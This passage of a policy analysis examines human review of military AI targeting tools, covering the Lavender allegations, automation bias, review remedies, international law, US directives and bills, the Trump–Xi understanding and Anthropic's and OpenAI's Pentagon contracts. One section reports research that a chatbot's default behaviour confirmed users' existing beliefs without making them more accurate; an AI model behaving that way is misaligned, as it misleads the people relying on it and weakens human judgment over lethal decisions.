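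### The Lavender case

The best-known allegation that approval became a formality concerns Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza. According to Human Rights Watch, as summarised in Adevărul's Romanian article *Când ajunge inteligența artificială să decidă cine moare*, Lavender scored residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, often using patterns in surveillance data. Social connections or frequent changes of phone could raise a person's score, so a man might get a higher score because his phone kept breaking and he had to replace it.

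The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 revealed the Lavender system in April 2024, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that the system was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was male.

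If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. At 20 seconds per person, ten reviewers could review all 37,000 in less than two 12-hour shifts. The check the officer described would have caught very few of the errors, because it could reveal that the system had marked a woman but not that it had confused a man with a militant of the same name. A second system, called Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted operators when a marked person reached a particular place, often the family home, so a strike based on one mistaken identification could kill several people.

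The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

The two sides disagree about what Lavender was and about what the analysts did. The second disagreement matters more, because even a simple database can replace human judgment if people approve whatever it produces. A rule requiring an independent examination does not show that every analyst carried one out, and one officer's account of taking 20 seconds does not show how long the others took.

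Kahn and colleagues believe that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong. Citing a Washington Post investigation from December 2024, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They make this argument in a footnote without setting out the evidence, so it cannot settle the dispute. If they are right, the weakness was that reviewers lacked the authority to refuse. Once a commander has ruled that 90 per cent certainty is enough, a reviewer has no grounds for rejecting a target at 90 per cent, however long she studies it, and training her to resist automation bias would not help.

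### Asking for proof that a house is a target

A user can also go wrong when the model does exactly what he asks. Young Journalists Club's *هشدار سنتکام نشان میدهد خطر هوش مصنوعی، ساخت مدارک سفارشی* retells, in Persian, an example that Andrew Moore, the first AI adviser to US Central Command, gave in a November 2026 interview. Someone in the military suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be connected with military activity. He asks an AI system to find evidence for the idea without testing it himself. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that seem to support him, but the house may still be the wrong target.

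The example is hypothetical, and its logic holds regardless of who repeats it. Young Journalists Club, an Iranian outlet that credits the Fars news agency, presents it alongside its own accusations against the American military.

Evidence supports a suspicion only if it is more likely to turn up when the suspicion is true than when it is false. Suppose one house in 1,000 in the district is a military site, and half of the military sites and a tenth of the ordinary houses have a black pickup parked outside. Among 100,000 houses, 50 military sites and 9,990 ordinary houses would have a pickup. A house with a pickup would therefore have about a 0.5% chance of being a military site, which is five times the chance for a house picked at random but still very low. Thousands more pictures of the same pickup would add almost no evidence, because they all record the same fact.

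The system also looked for signs of military activity because the user asked for them, so the results might leave out the builder's licence registered at the address or the children who leave for school each morning. He appears to have plenty of independent information, but the system selected it based on his own suspicion. His commander is in no better position to judge the case. Looking at each of the 15,000 items for one second would take more than four hours, so the commander is likely to see the number and conclude that the case is strong.

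Research on chatbots supports the same conclusion. Defense One cites a Princeton paper from February 2026, which found that a popular chatbot's default behaviour had much the same effect as showing people evidence for what they already believed. They became more confident but came no closer to the truth. Researchers at Wharton found that users spent less and less time checking a model's answers and sometimes relied on answers they knew were wrong. Neither finding concerned soldiers, but the military's own chatbots are built on similar commercial models.

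### Making reviewers check

Holbrook and colleagues suggest one remedy, which is to hide the recommendation until the human has made a judgment. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which measures that made people think more analytically reduced overreliance on AI, though the participants were planning healthy meals rather than making military decisions.

Hiding the advice may not be enough. The participants in Holbrook's drone simulation gave their own answer before the robot spoke, and most of them abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Hiding the advice would work better if the software also kept the officer's first answer and sent every disagreement to a second officer, who would see the evidence but neither answer. An officer who writes down her reasons after studying the evidence for half an hour may also hold to them more firmly than someone who saw an image for 0.65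 seconds. The method doesn't help with filtering, because nobody can form a first opinion about a depot that the model has already removed.

Planted errors test whether reviewers are really checking. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. A targeting exercise could include a bus garage labelled as a fuel depot, with photographs in the target folder that reveal the mistake. In a real operation, the software would have to withdraw the false target automatically, or an error the reviewer missed could lead to an actual strike.

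A simple measure is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer rejects 2 of those 10, review catches 20 per cent of the errors, and the other 8 go forward with human approval.

A force needs to know how many sound targets a reviewer rejects as well as what percentage of errors the reviewer catches. Someone who rejected every fifth recommendation without reading it would catch about 20 per cent of the errors, but would also reject around 18 of the 90 sound targets. Ten errors are also too few for a firm conclusion. A reviewer who catches 2 out of 10 might have a true rate of about 3 to 56 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With 20 caught out of 100, the range narrows to between 13 and 29 per cent, so a force would need to pool results from many exercises.

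Showing contrary evidence addresses the problem in Moore's example. The software could show material in favour of a target only alongside the best material against it, or another analyst could search for signs that the house is an ordinary home. The display should consist of evidence, not merely an argument. Kahn and colleagues warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They cite research from 2025 in which the most effective designs encouraged users to verify the output independently. The officer can verify a photograph of a school bus outside the house, whereas a paragraph headed "possible concerns" might only reassure her that the model has been thorough.

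A cap on the number of targets protects the time for all of this. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the cap as reviewers × hours worked × 60 ÷ the minimum number of minutes per target. With ten reviewers, 12 hours and a minimum of 30 minutes, the limit is 240. A cap doesn't ensure that reviewers use the time well, so it works best alongside planted errors. It could also prevent a timely strike if the 241st target is a missile launcher about to fire. A commander could keep some reviewers free for such cases, though under pressure more and more targets might seem urgent.

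Neither Holbrook's team nor Kahn's tested these remedies on targeting staff, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on experiments in other fields. The remedies would also need staff to run them. According to Young Journalists Club, the US Government Accountability Office reported in October 2026 that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts for responsible AI by February. Defense One found little sign that the Pentagon was monitoring how AI tools affect their users.

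### Whether people do better alone

Defenders of these tools reply that unaided humans also make terrible mistakes. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, argued in 2021 that AI could eventually reduce civilian casualties by identifying targets better than people do. According to The Western Journal, he cited an analysis of civilian casualties that US forces had caused in Afghanistan, in which misidentification accounted for about half of the cases examined. The figure is third-hand and covers only those cases, but it is a serious objection to treating human judgment as the safe alternative.

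People can also die when operators trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

A fair test compares staff alone, the tool alone, and staff with the tool, all working on the same folders. Suppose staff alone misidentify 10 targets in 100 and the tool misidentifies 5. Staff who always defer to the tool will also misidentify 5, while staff who catch three of its errors and add none of their own will misidentify only 2. Always deferring can therefore save lives compared with unaided work, but the approval contributes nothing, and staff who always defer would still catch no errors if the tool's error rate rose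 to 30 in 100. A force that wants to rely on the tool's accuracy should say so and test the tool accordingly, because calling the result a human decision would wrongly imply that the approval is a safeguard.

Defenders also argue that faster analysis can free time for judgment. Keith Alexander, a former director of the National Security Agency, described a case from Iraq in which intercepted intelligence took 16 hours to reach the people who needed it to locate targets. MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director* (2026) reports that operational staff and engineers redesigned the process and cut the delay to about a minute. Nobody had been using those 16 hours to think, so cutting them did not reduce human judgment. Alexander added that trained people are still the best way to detect bad data. Moore similarly argues that the speed of AI should give people more time to judge, not replace their judgment.

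Whether a tool that saves reviewers time gives them longer to judge each target depends on how commanders use that time. Suppose ten reviewers handle 100 targets in a 12-hour day, which gives them 72 minutes for each. They spend 60 minutes collecting the material and 12 judging it. A tool then cuts the collecting to ten minutes. The reviewers could now spend 62 minutes judging each of the same 100 targets, or they could keep to 12 minutes and process 327. A former senior military official who had worked on AI in combat described pressure to process more targets. He told Defense One that after about two weeks of any conflict, a force has worked through its prepared list, and commanders begin to ask how fast it can generate more targets.

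## What law and military policy reserve for humans

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Because it covers planners as well as the commander who gives the order, it applies at the stage where AI decision-support tools are used most. A staff officer who picks a fuel depot from a model's list and builds a strike around it is planning an attack, even if someone else later signs the order. The officer has the same duties as if another officer had written the list.

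Planners must therefore take the precautions described earlier, such as doing everything feasible to verify the depot. The article's third paragraph adds a less familiar duty. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least. A filter can defeat the purpose of this duty without anyone noticing. In the earlier example, a model showed an analyst 40 fuel sites near houses and dropped 60 others, many of them in open desert. Planners could pick the safest of the 40 in good faith and still endanger civilians more than necessary. The duty applies only "when a choice is possible". Choosing the filter was part of the planning, which weakens the argument a lawyer might make that planners cannot choose a site they were never shown.

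Much depends on the word "feasible". When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the word means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. It also declared that planners and commanders have to rely on information from all sources reasonably available to them. An officer who approves a model's coordinates without looking at photographs of the site already on file would struggle to meet that standard.

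About 175 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, so the treaty bound neither side in the 2026 air campaign. Israel did not sign. Customary law, which comes from what states do because they believe the law requires it, still binds all three. The Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law lists the duties to verify targets and take precautions, and the United States accepts the core of these duties, although it has criticised the study's methods. In its law of war manual, the Pentagon also takes the view that the rules on attacks impose obligations on people, not weapons.

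The ICRC also holds that people bear the legal duty when AI is used. It adds that individuals must make the legal determinations themselves, so a tool's output can inform a determination but not replace it. This is a further requirement, because someone can bear a duty without performing every part of it. A company must file accurate accounts, for example, but may let software add up the figures. The treaty's wording supports the ICRC's requirement well for proportionality, since "excessive" calls for judgment. The support is weaker for verification, because a force that left a tool switched off might not be doing everything feasible if the tool identified depots more accurately than its staff did. The ICRC accepts that careful use can improve compliance, and suggests tools that recognise protective emblems such as the red cross.

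### Whether weapons reviews reach advisory software

Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A missile is a means of warfare, but a program that ranks fuel depots is not a weapon, and whether it is part of a "method" is debatable.

In the ICRC's view, states must review a decision-support system if it is part of a weapon system or of the process by which a force expects to use one. The ICRC recommends that states also review all other AI tools that inform decisions to use force or detain people, at least as good practice. Reviewers should also consider automation bias, which means examining how officers use the system as well as its code.

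This reading is too broad. It would require a legal review of anything that influences how forces use weapons, including maps, training courses and weather forecasts, which are not expected to undergo one. The earlier test of participation would be a workable boundary. Under that test, a tool would need a review if its output decides some part of an attack and no human judges that part on other grounds. A tool that ranks targets for a busy staff would probably need a review, while one that reconciles supply records usually would not.

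General-purpose models are also harder to review. The same language model can summarise supply records and propose targets, so a general finding that the model is lawful would be of little use. Lawyers would have to review a defined use, such as nominating buildings as targets based on a month of intelligence reports. The ICRC also wants the review updated whenever a change alters what the tool does. That would be difficult under the Pentagon's January strategy, which aims to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release.

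Article 36 does not bind the United States as treaty law, but the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review before the department buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system. A remote planning tool therefore gets a review under the directive only if it counts as part of a weapon system.

### Reading Directive 3000.09

The directive covers the design, purchase, testing and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The last exclusion appears to cover a model that reads reports in a data centre and proposes a list of depots.

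A remote model could arguably still count as part of a weapon system. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Pentagon's dictionary, which includes weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel they need to be self-sufficient. A remote model that sends drones new targets in flight could be such a service. A model that ranked the depots last week is much harder to fit into the definition, because the missiles would work just as well with a list from another source.

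The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon adds to the confusion. It mentions cueing potential targets to operators and prioritising selected ones, which are close to what Maven reportedly does, but it treats them as functions of a weapon. The directive could therefore cover a target ranking produced by a missile battery's own software but not the same ranking produced in a planning office, although the effect on the people near the depot would be identical.

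Even if a planning tool did count, it would normally belong to a semi-autonomous system, because an operator still selects the targets. Such systems do not need the senior review that most new autonomous weapons go through, but they do need realistic testing, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, and data sources that the relevant staff can audit. All of these would help an officer who has to approve ten sets of coordinates by ticking ten boxes.

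The directive's central requirement is that the design of a weapon must "allow" its users "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate", and a weapon that allows judgment does not guarantee that anybody exercises it. The US government explained in a 2018 paper for the UN weapons talks that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgment through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. A commander who sends an armed drone into an empty desert valley for one hour, with orders to attack any tank there, could satisfy the requirement without approving individual targets.

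Review procedures give the phrase most of its practical meaning. Before formal development of an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that its design permits such judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". Because this wording includes planning, they could ask where the weapon's targets come from. A similar group checks again before the weapon enters service and also looks at training and doctrine. The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews if there is an urgent military need. The directive does not rule out any type of weapon in advance, as Breaking Defense reported when the current version came out in 2023.

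That version was due for replacement in 2026. On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum also requires a yearly review and reverses several oversight requirements from the Biden administration. A week after the memorandum appeared, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a new text shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. In July Tan still described the update as pending. As of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to American policy. Some suppliers' contracts also rely on the directive, so any change in its wording would affect them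 too.

A new policy text could cover planning tools. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This would end the odd difference in how policy treats the missile battery and the planning office. The Pentagon would also have to decide where the chain begins. If it starts with the first report about the depot, an update to a program that summarises documents might need the same testing as an update to a missile. A narrower definition could start the chain when software proposes a particular target, which is also when a mistake begins to threaten particular people.

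### Britain and China

Britain's main rule is *JSP 936*, a Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024. It applies to AI across the armed forces and the ministry, including planning tools that do not control weapons. It makes senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI in their organisations, requires teams to assess the risks of each project, and sends riskier projects higher up for approval. The British counterpart to the American phrase is "context-appropriate human involvement", which the ministry's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, uses for weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

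The British term "context-appropriate" is no more precise than the American "appropriate", and involvement is arguably less than judgment. The British approach is better because it covers more. Under *JSP 936*, a model that ranks depots for a British headquarters should have a responsible officer and a written risk assessment, whereas Directive 3000.09 may require neither for its American equivalent. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI do require personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to remain responsible for what they deploy. One weakness of *JSP 936* is that the ministry can rewrite it without going to Parliament.

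China's formal proposals cover a very small class of weapons. Its 2022 paper for the UN talks described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, they operate without human control at any stage, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn beyond human expectations. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five, so a drone with an off switch would not qualify, and software that recommends a target would be even further from qualifying.

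Chinese leaders use broader language at summits. Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*, reports that, by China's account of the September 2026 talks in Washington, Xi told Trump the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. It is hard to tell what "human control" would require of a Chinese headquarters. China has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 57 binds its planners as treaty law, but the summit language does not specify what a planner must check before accepting a recommendation.

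### Nuclear weapons, the strictest case

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The commitment was specific, but it was political and had no means of inspection.

Congress wrote the same principle into the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 a month later. Under section 1638, US policy is that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out the President's decision requires positive human action. A statute is harder to abandon quietly than a summit statement, though a declaration of policy carries no penalty.

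Both texts deal with the end of the process. Suppose a model reports with 94 per cent confidence that 200 missiles are on their way, recommends one of three responses and shows a six-minute countdown. The President chooses the recommended response and officers carry it out by hand. Humans have made the decision and taken every positive action, but everything the President knows about the attack came from the model. The Pentagon's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* covered this better, because it promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing" the President's decision as well as to executing it.

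The ICRC wants AI decision-support systems kept out of nuclear command and control completely. Members of Congress disagree about how early in the process a ban should begin. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that ban in a separate bill.

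| Text | What it reserves or forbids | Could a remote tool still advise? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Positive human action to carry out the President's decision | Yes |
| Senate committee draft, 2026 | No AI for the decision to launch or detonate | Probably, on targets and warning |
| Gillibrand bill, 2026 | No AI in nuclear targeting | Not on targets |
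| ICRC recommendation, 2025 | No AI decision support in nuclear command and control | No |

Excluding AI completely from nuclear decisions could remove a useful check. Software that compared satellite warnings with radar might have exposed the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov had to judge for himself in 1983. But if the software missed a false alarm or produced one, a leader would have only a few minutes to find the mistake. A headquarters that discovers an error in its list of depots can stop the remaining strikes, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile. That difference justifies a stricter rule for nuclear weapons than for other planning, one that covers the warning and the options as well as the final order.

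### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence" or SI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He added that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

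No written statement from the talks contains the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump spoke in general terms of "joint guardrails" and that the White House did not answer a request for more detail. In the Chinese account, given in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on the official news agency Xinhua, Xi called on the two sides to guard against the safety risks of AI and to ensure that it always remains under human control. The account does not present this as something the two men had agreed, and it does not single out military decisions.

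The two accounts are compatible, since a general wish for human control would include military uses. Bessent may have been describing a part of the conversation that China chose not to publish. But his is the only detailed account, and he gave it in a television interview as Treasury Secretary, so his exact wording is only weak evidence of what was said.

Bessent's sentences also differ in scope. "Any military decisions" would include choosing a route for a supply lorry. "Major military actions" covers far less, and a rule about how an operation is "launched" might apply only to its first order. He gave no threshold for "major", such as a number of targets or expected deaths, or a type of weapon. A single strike on the fuel depot would probably fall below any such threshold. A campaign against 13,000 targets would exceed it, but one presidential order launches a campaign. On the narrowest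 reading, that order would satisfy the understanding for every later strike.

"Involved" is weaker still. An analyst who types a question into a planning tool is involved, and so is an operator who has ten seconds to stop a strike. On the ladder from informing to acting alone, requiring human involvement excludes only the top rung, and perhaps not even that if somebody set the limits beforehand. Bessent's phrase about decisions "that SI makes" also seems to conflict with Hegseth's assurance that humans make them. Bessent may have been speaking loosely, but an agreement meant to reserve decisions for people would need to avoid that phrase.

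Neither government could easily check the other's compliance, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show whether an officer read the folder before approving a strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide faster than their adversaries. He said that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. The understanding could still be useful as a subject for dialogue between the two governments, and officials could start by agreeing on a list of decisions. At present it is less specific than the Lima statement, which concerned one decision and used the word "control".

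### The bills in Congress

The Senate committee's draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June, is the most developed attempt to turn American policy into law. The draft repeats the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment, and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Under the draft, this involves human operators being able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system keeping records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place.

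The records would help most with decision support. An investigator would learn much more from seeing why the software ranked the depot above the bridge than from seeing only that an officer clicked "approve". The duty to keep these records will apply to a planning tool only if the final act defines the systems it covers to include such tools. The Pentagon's office for operational testing would have to ensure that the covered systems work in realistic conditions, although the Arms Control Association notes that the administration has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds.

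Most of the draft follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reports that their version would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". Under that wording, human control compensates for unreliable AI, so a military could drop it once the AI improved. The ICRC, by contrast, holds that a person must determine whether an attack is lawful, however accurate the software becomes.

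Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June. The first, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), sets requirements for human judgment in the use of force "by autonomous weapon systems", so a separate planning tool seems to lie outside its main purpose. The second, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act, deals with decision support indirectly. It would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects its personnel's skills, according to the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*. An officer who can no longer read a target folder unaided cannot supply the judgment that the first bill protects. The Senate draft incorporated substantial parts of the first bill, and Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the provision as writing the Pentagon's 2023 policy into law. Neither bill had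 passed on its own when Frudd wrote in late November.

Two other proposals address the tools more directly. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, covers weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action". These verbs describe nearly everything that Maven and the Las Vegas planning tools do. However, the bill covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it could again leave out software in a planning office.

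In the House, two Democrats and a Republican introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that for the first five years commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. Of these proposals, only this one specifies what an officer should do with a model's recommendation. The bill's general rule is looser. It requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so a force could choose the weakest of the three. The bill exempts missile defence, where waiting for a second source could mean failing to intercept a missile in time.

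By early December none of this was law. The House and Senate still had to agree on a defence bill and pass it, as The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) explained in mid-November, and they were divided over Iran and the size of the defence budget. Senator Tim Kaine expected the bill to be settled together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Their proposals may survive, because Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee.

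Meanwhile, the Pentagon aims to establish a new Autonomous Warfare Command by next October, according to a memo published on 3 December and reported in Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The command could be operating before Congress decides what human judgment its systems must allow.

### The United Nations and the REAIM summits

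Two UN processes each cover part of the subject. In Geneva, a group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The group works by consensus, so one government can block a text. Its mandate led up to a review conference scheduled for November 2026, and no treaty on autonomous weapons is in force yet. Even if the group reached an agreement, it would not restrict most planning tools, because the group deals with weapons that select and attack targets themselves.

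The General Assembly's process is wider but has less authority. In December 2024 it adopted Resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, which affirms that international law applies and asks states for their views. A further resolution in 2025 provided for informal exchanges in Geneva during 2026. Neither resolution sets rules that military planners must follow. The process clearly covers decision support, which the ICRC named in its submission as one of three military uses of AI that pose particularly serious risks to people in armed conflict.

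REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, has also covered more than weapons from the start. The call to action from its first meeting, in The Hague in 2023, recognised that AI can shape decisions and that humans should remain responsible for them. The United States and China, the two countries that buy the most military AI, both supported it. The blueprint from the 2024 meeting in Seoul asked states to keep human control over actions critical to informing and executing decisions about nuclear weapons, but China did not endorse it. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, about 35 of 85 countries endorsed a set of principles, but the United States and China did not. None of these texts is binding.

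### Whether existing law is enough

There are good reasons to think the law needs no addition. Article 57 already covers planners whatever tools they use. Under it, a commander who approves a model's list without looking at other available evidence has not done everything feasible to verify it. New rules also age quickly. Directive 3000.09 is hard to apply to software that shapes an attack from a planning office because its duties are tied to the definition of a weapon system. A list of forbidden tools could also encourage people to assume that any tool not on it is allowed.

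Existing law is weakest when AI tools make targeting very fast. Suppose a headquarters with ten reviewers decides to strike 1,000 targets a day. Each target gets about seven minutes, and the staff can truthfully claim that nothing more was feasible. Choosing this pace seems to be a planning decision in itself, subject to the same precautions, but Article 57 sets no minimum review time and requires no record of what the reviewer read. An outsider would therefore find it very hard to show that the pace had made verification impossible.

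The House bill's requirement for a second source would make a failure easier to see. If the check took five minutes per target, 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, or seven people each working a 12-hour shift. A large force can spare that many people. It would be harder to decide what counts as a source "that is not AI". A satellite photograph might qualify, but perhaps not if a model picked it out of 10,000 others, and an informant's report might not qualify if a model translated it. The safest reading would require evidence that a person has examined in its original form. Such evidence may become scarcer as AI spreads through intelligence work, and the requirement would expire after five years, possibly when officers need it most.

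A ban on AI recommendations in targeting is harder to justify, because it would also remove tools that warn planners about, for example, a school beside a depot. There is a better case for adding a few procedural rules to the existing duties. These would require a source independent of the model for each target, a record of what the reviewer saw, and a new legal review when an update changes how the tool finds or ranks targets. The rules would apply wherever software proposes a target, so nobody would first have to decide whether a data centre is part of a weapon.

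## What suppliers forbid and what they can see

While Congress debates its bills, some of the most specific limits on military AI are in suppliers' contracts. A supplier can forbid certain uses, but the ban has little force if the supplier cannot detect violations, and on a classified network it may see almost nothing of how its AI is used.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, most of them undisputed. By January 2026, the company's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

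In autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon said Anthropic would have to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Hegseth required similar wording in all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

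At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would keep it out of sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

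Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave its reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic's terms would give it an "operational veto", that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude that their contract clearly allowed. But before Hegseth formally designated the company a national security risk on 3 March, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, which weakens the last point. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract.

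### Where the litigation stands

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On 27 August the California court set aside the designation under the first statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system. The court held that openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

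Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic lost in the federal appeals court in Washington a month later. The second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" instead of an adversary. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, reports that two of the three judges thought the statute also covered suppliers with good motives. They wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is about deceit and does not cover a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own restrictions.

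Both courts could be right about the designations, since the statutes differ. Their findings on free speech are harder to reconcile because the cases share the same facts and record, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The California court found that the government acted because of Anthropic's public statements, while the appeals court found that the reason was the company's refusal of a contract term.

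For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts under the second statute, while a permanent injunction from a court in California blocks the first designation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. Anthropic may soon have little military business left to recover, since Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, described a fast-tracked migration to other models.

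### OpenAI's clause, phrase by phrase

On 28 February, OpenAI published the central clause of its own agreement with the Pentagon. The clause allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", close to the wording Anthropic had refused. It also sets two limits, one on autonomous weapons and one on other important decisions.

Under the first limit, the Pentagon will not use the model to "independently direct" autonomous weapons in certain cases. Both words narrow the ban. If a model proposes the fuel depot as a target and an officer ticks a box to approve it, the model has not directed the weapon independently, even if the officer read nothing. "Direct" also seems to leave out earlier work, such as finding and ranking targets. OpenAI's own red line, stated on the same page, omits "independently" and rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems, but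 the Pentagon signed the narrower clause.

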